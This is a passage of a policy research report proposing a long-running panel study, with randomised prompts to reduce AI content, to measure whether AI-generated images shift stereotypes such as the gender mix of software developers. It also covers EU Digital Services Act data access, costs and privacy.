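Researchers should report the spread of answers separately from the average. With 3,000 fresh respondents a year, they would have a good chance of detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation between two years, if answers roughly follow a bell curve. But opinion can shift without changing either figure. Suppose two equal groups rely on different AI models, and their average answers drift from 80% to 84% in one group and 76% in the other, while the standard deviation within each group shrinks from 10 points to 9.2. The national average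 stays at 80% and the national standard deviation stays at about 10 points. To detect such a change, researchers need to ask panel members which AI models they use and report the average and spread for each group of users.

### Randomly prompting people to see less AI content

Yearly records of exposure and belief still don't establish whether one caused the other. A programme cannot ban half a country from looking at AI pictures, but it can encourage randomly chosen members to see fewer, which statisticians call an encouragement design. According to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, TikTok announced a control in 2025 that lets users see more or less AI-generated content. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the policies of 40 social media platforms in the spring of 2025 and found that about two thirds addressed AI content explicitly. Some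 offered users ways to control how much of it appeared in their feeds.

Suppose researchers send 5,000 members a message explaining how to see less AI content, and another 5,000 a message about an unrelated setting, such as screen brightness.

| | Prompted | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who turn AI content down | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Average guess of men's share of developers, a year later | 79.9% | 80.0% | −0.1 points |

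Only a quarter of the prompted group changed anything because of the message, so the effect on those people must be about four times the average difference:

effect of the setting = difference in belief / difference in use = −0.1 / 0.25 = −0.4 points

Blank and colleagues used the same instrumental-variable division for ChatGPT, but their instrument was old browsing habits rather than a random message. If logs show that the setting removes half of the AI content from a feed, and effects are proportional to exposure, removing all of it would lower the guess by 0.8 points.

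The estimate is valid only if the message affects beliefs solely by changing what people see. A message that warns people about AI pictures might make them distrust the pictures they still see, so the wording should be neutral. The result also applies only to people the message can persuade, who may be less attached to AI content than everyone else.

Low uptake is the bigger practical problem, because dividing by the difference in use multiplies the error as well. With 5,000 people per group, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7 between first and last answers, the −0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.28 points either way. Dividing by a difference in use of 25 percentage points widens that margin to about 1.1 points, so the effect of the setting could be anything from −1.5 to +0.7. If interviewers paid members a little and helped them change the setting, and the difference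 in use rose to 60 percentage points, the margin would shrink to about half a point. The sample needed falls with the square of the difference in use, so this increase would reduce the margin almost as much as recruiting six times as many people.

EU law requires large platforms to let users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, but researchers could not use this choice to measure how AI content affects beliefs, because switching would change everything in the feed. Under the *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), issued by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, platforms must present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled one.

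### Rules to fix before the first result

A programme that measures dozens of beliefs in several ways every year will produce some apparent trends by chance. Its staff should therefore decide in advance how they will interpret the results, and publish those decisions.

One safeguard is to measure control beliefs that AI content should not affect, such as the share of adults who live alone, or the gender mix of an occupation that AI and human-made pictures show in the same proportions. If control beliefs move as much as the stereotype does, the cause is something general, such as a change of survey software or a shift in national mood. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 control beliefs will appear to move by chance. If the beliefs were independent, four or more of 20 would do so less than 2% of the time, so a result like that suggests a problem with the method. Another check is whether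 next year's exposure correlates with this year's change in belief. Later exposure cannot have caused the earlier change, so a correlation probably comes from a lasting difference between people.

The programme also needs a smallest effect of interest, and 0.1 standard deviations over ten years is a reasonable choice. On the guess about developers, that is one percentage point, or a tenth of a point a year, which is between a third and a half of the pace of the fastest-changing stereotypes on record. A shift of that size can raise the number of people with extreme beliefs by about a quarter. Setting this threshold also lets researchers interpret a null result. If the whole 90% interval for the effect lies between −1 and +1 point, they can report that the effect is too small to matter. If the interval includes both zero and values beyond one point, they have to report that the result is inconclusive.

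The programme needs a rule for repeated testing. If researchers test at the 5% level every second year for ten years, adding new data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. To limit this risk, medical trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each later test. With five tests, the first needs a p-value below 0.00001 and the last a p-value below about 0.04. The rule suits slow drift because little change can have built up in the first two years, so a dramatic early result is more likely to be a mistake.

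Finally, the programme should publish every result on a fixed date, including null results and results for the control beliefs. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with natural experiments, where a few published successes can make a small effect look several times its true size.

### A worked design: Germany and software developers

Suppose the German government wants to know whether AI content is changing people's average guess of the percentage of software developers who are men. No baseline survey supplies the starting values, so these are assumptions: an average guess of 80%, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's first and last answers. Half the panel receives paid help with the settings that reduce AI content, on every platform that has them. This help raises the share of people who use the settings by 60 percentage points, and the settings remove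 half of the AI content.

With 10,000 people still answering in each group, the smallest difference the study has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × 10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7²) / 10,000) ≈ 0.28 points

The prompts cut the prompted group's average exposure to AI content by only 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so the gap between the two groups grows at 30% of the rate at which AI content shifts beliefs. If AI content shifts beliefs by 0.1 points a year, the gap grows by 0.03 points a year and takes about nine years to reach 0.28. The last column of the table instead assumes that platforms remove 90% of AI content from the feeds of a random half of the panel.

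| True yearly effect of AI content | Years to detection with prompts | Years to detection with platforms' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | 9 | 3 |
| 0.05 points | 19 | 6 |

If 5% of members leave every year, the programme must recruit about 33,000 people to have 20,000 after ten years. That is roughly the size of Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984. Over that long, the correlation between first and last answers might fall to 0.5, which would increase the time needed to detect the gap between the groups from nine years to eleven. All these times assume that effects accumulate. If each week's effect fades within a month or two, the gap will stop growing early and may never become detectable. To learn more about fading, researchers could ask a random half of the prompted group to turn AI content back up after five years,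 though a gap this small would give only a rough answer.

After ten years, the main possible results would mean the following.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The prompted group guesses 0.3 points lower, and control beliefs match | AI content raised the average guess by about 1 point (between 0.3 and 1.7) |
| The groups differ by 0.1 points or less | Any effect is below the smallest effect of interest |
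| The prompted group guesses 0.15 points lower | Inconclusive |
| The prompted group guesses 0.3 points higher | AI content has been lowering the guess, as text like Gemini's profiles might |
| The groups also differ on control beliefs | The prompts changed how people answer, so the comparison is invalid |
| Both groups move together, and control beliefs do not | Either AI content affects both groups or something else is changing this belief |

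The design can detect when AI content is keeping a belief from changing. If the comparison group still guesses 80% after ten years while the prompted group has fallen to 79.7%, a national survey would show an almost flat line, but the difference between the groups would show that the average would have dropped without AI content. The design cannot detect effects that reach the prompted group through friends, news sites or advertisements, so its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

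### What exists in 2026

Platforms hold most of the data on feeds that a monitoring programme needs, and access to it has narrowed. Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main attempt to reverse this. Its strictest rules apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from these services.

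Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. The European Commission (2025) explains that they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to conference notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns.

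Article 40(4) matters more here because it covers non-public data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, these include personalised recommendation histories, which are close to the record of exposure the programme needs. National regulators, mostly the Irish one, vet the applicants. Research on stereotypes appears to qualify, since the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the regulators' joint body, lists non-discrimination among the fundamental rights that platforms can put at risk.

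The regulators had received 49 applications for data access by this route by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that none had succeeded, as reported in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

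Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. They applied for TikTok data on paid political content on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. About 80 working days later, they learned that they had failed on five of seven counts. For example, they had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security officers should help prepare.

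Several conditions would make it harder to run a monitoring programme on data requested under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Researchers need a separate application for each platform, and they must show that they cannot get the data by other means, so a working data-donation scheme might count against them. They also have to name the data they want without knowing what the company holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission's detailed rules do not require these to be complete, and Weller called them superficial. However, applicants need not be based in the EU, and they can ask for data missing from the catalogues. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own randomised tests of new features, which could show how a change in AI content altered what people watched. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT came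 under the strictest DSA rules in August 2026, as a search engine. That may give researchers a way to request some chatbot data.

The same law requires the largest platforms to report on their systemic risks every year, but it does not require them to survey what their users believe. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that generative AI now features in companies' assessments of almost every kind of harm. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic content on the platform. Kapwing cites a TikTok figure of 1.3 billion labelled videos by November 2025. The two figures differ by a factor of 17, probably because the smaller one covers one year in the EU and the larger one covers all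 years worldwide, and neither measures exposure. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the platforms' assessments of risks to public debate and called for measurable indicators that outsiders can check. Regularly publishing the share of viewing time spent on AI content would be a good start.

International reviews do not fill the gap either. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or more effective than human persuasion. They suggest that distributing content often costs more than making it, that people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life, and that competing views weaken the influence of any single source. Distribution costs hardly limit stereotyped pictures, because websites and feeds distribute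 them routinely. Bengio and colleagues call for research under realistic conditions and on the systems that distribute content, but note that ethical concerns make such tests difficult. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

Judging by published work, researchers have built pieces of each part but nobody runs the whole of any of them.

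| Part | What exists | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content index | One-off audits of generators | A regular series with fixed prompts and matching human-made pictures |
| Exposure sample | Ipsos's browsing panel, small collections of donated histories | Logs of pictures and video from a random sample |
| Belief panel | Project Implicit's volunteers, national surveys | Yearly questions on occupational stereotypes, linked to members' logs |
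| Randomisation | Settings that reduce AI content | Random prompts with beliefs as the outcome |

### Objections to monitoring beliefs

The design is expensive. At €25 for an online interview and €200 for one in person, the German panel's interviews would cost about €1.1 million a year. Prompts, logging, coding and staff might bring the total to €3 million a year, or €30 million over ten years. The same panel could follow 30 stereotypes for little more than the price of one. For comparison, paying 20,000 people to change channels for four weeks, at the rates of the Fox News trial, would cost $7 million. Whether €30 million is reasonable depends on how much the results would change what a government does. If it would regulate image generators in the same way regardless, it should not pay for the panel.

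Linking a log of what people look at to their opinions of other social groups would create a very sensitive archive. Some answers would reveal political opinions, which EU law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data, and a feed also contains posts by people who never agreed to take part. Software could reduce the risk by classifying each picture on the member's own device and sending researchers only the result, for example "man, office, probably synthetic". But nobody could then re-examine old pictures with a better detector, so researchers would have to keep a small sample of pictures under tight security. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a platform should also stop collecting data to profile a person while that person uses a feed without profiling, so these members may have less history to donate.

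The main estimate does not require anyone to decide which beliefs are distorted, because it compares two groups to measure how far AI content moved a belief, whether towards the truth or away from it. Labour statistics can show whether a guess about how many developers are women is accurate, but no statistic can settle whether women are suited to the work. Choosing which beliefs to track is still a political judgement, and people who share one outlook would look for drift in one direction only. The programme should therefore include beliefs that AI content might push either way, such as overestimates of the share of women in software, and groups with different politics should be able to add questions.

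Political misuse is a more serious worry. A government that learned which content shifts beliefs could use that knowledge for propaganda, or cite a small shift as a reason to censor. It would help to make the programme independent of ministers, as many countries do with their statistics offices, and to publish the results to everyone at once. No rule can guarantee that a future government will respect this, which is a good reason to collect only the data the research questions require and to delete individual logs on a fixed schedule. But platforms can already run such experiments on their own users in secret, and a public programme would at least let outsiders see the effects.

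Platforms could also undermine the programme by removing a setting halfway through or changing what it does. Most of the measurement doesn't depend on them, because it uses donated histories and software on members' own devices. The randomised part is more vulnerable to such changes. In the German example, platform cooperation cuts the time needed to detect an effect of 0.1 points a year from nine years to three, which no arrangement based on volunteers can match.

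A government with a small budget should start by auditing content, because a developer whose generator draws 97% of programmers as men can fix that now, without waiting ten years to learn whether anyone's beliefs have moved. A year of quarterly image audits would cost less than €30,000 in generation fees, plus the coding. But audits cannot show which skews matter, or whether a correction has gone too far, as Gemini's profiles of mostly female developers suggest it can. Beliefs also have to be recorded at the time, since nobody can now ask people what they believed about developers in 2021. It would therefore be worth adding a few fixed questions to an existing random-sample survey in 2027, even if the rest of the programme is never funded.
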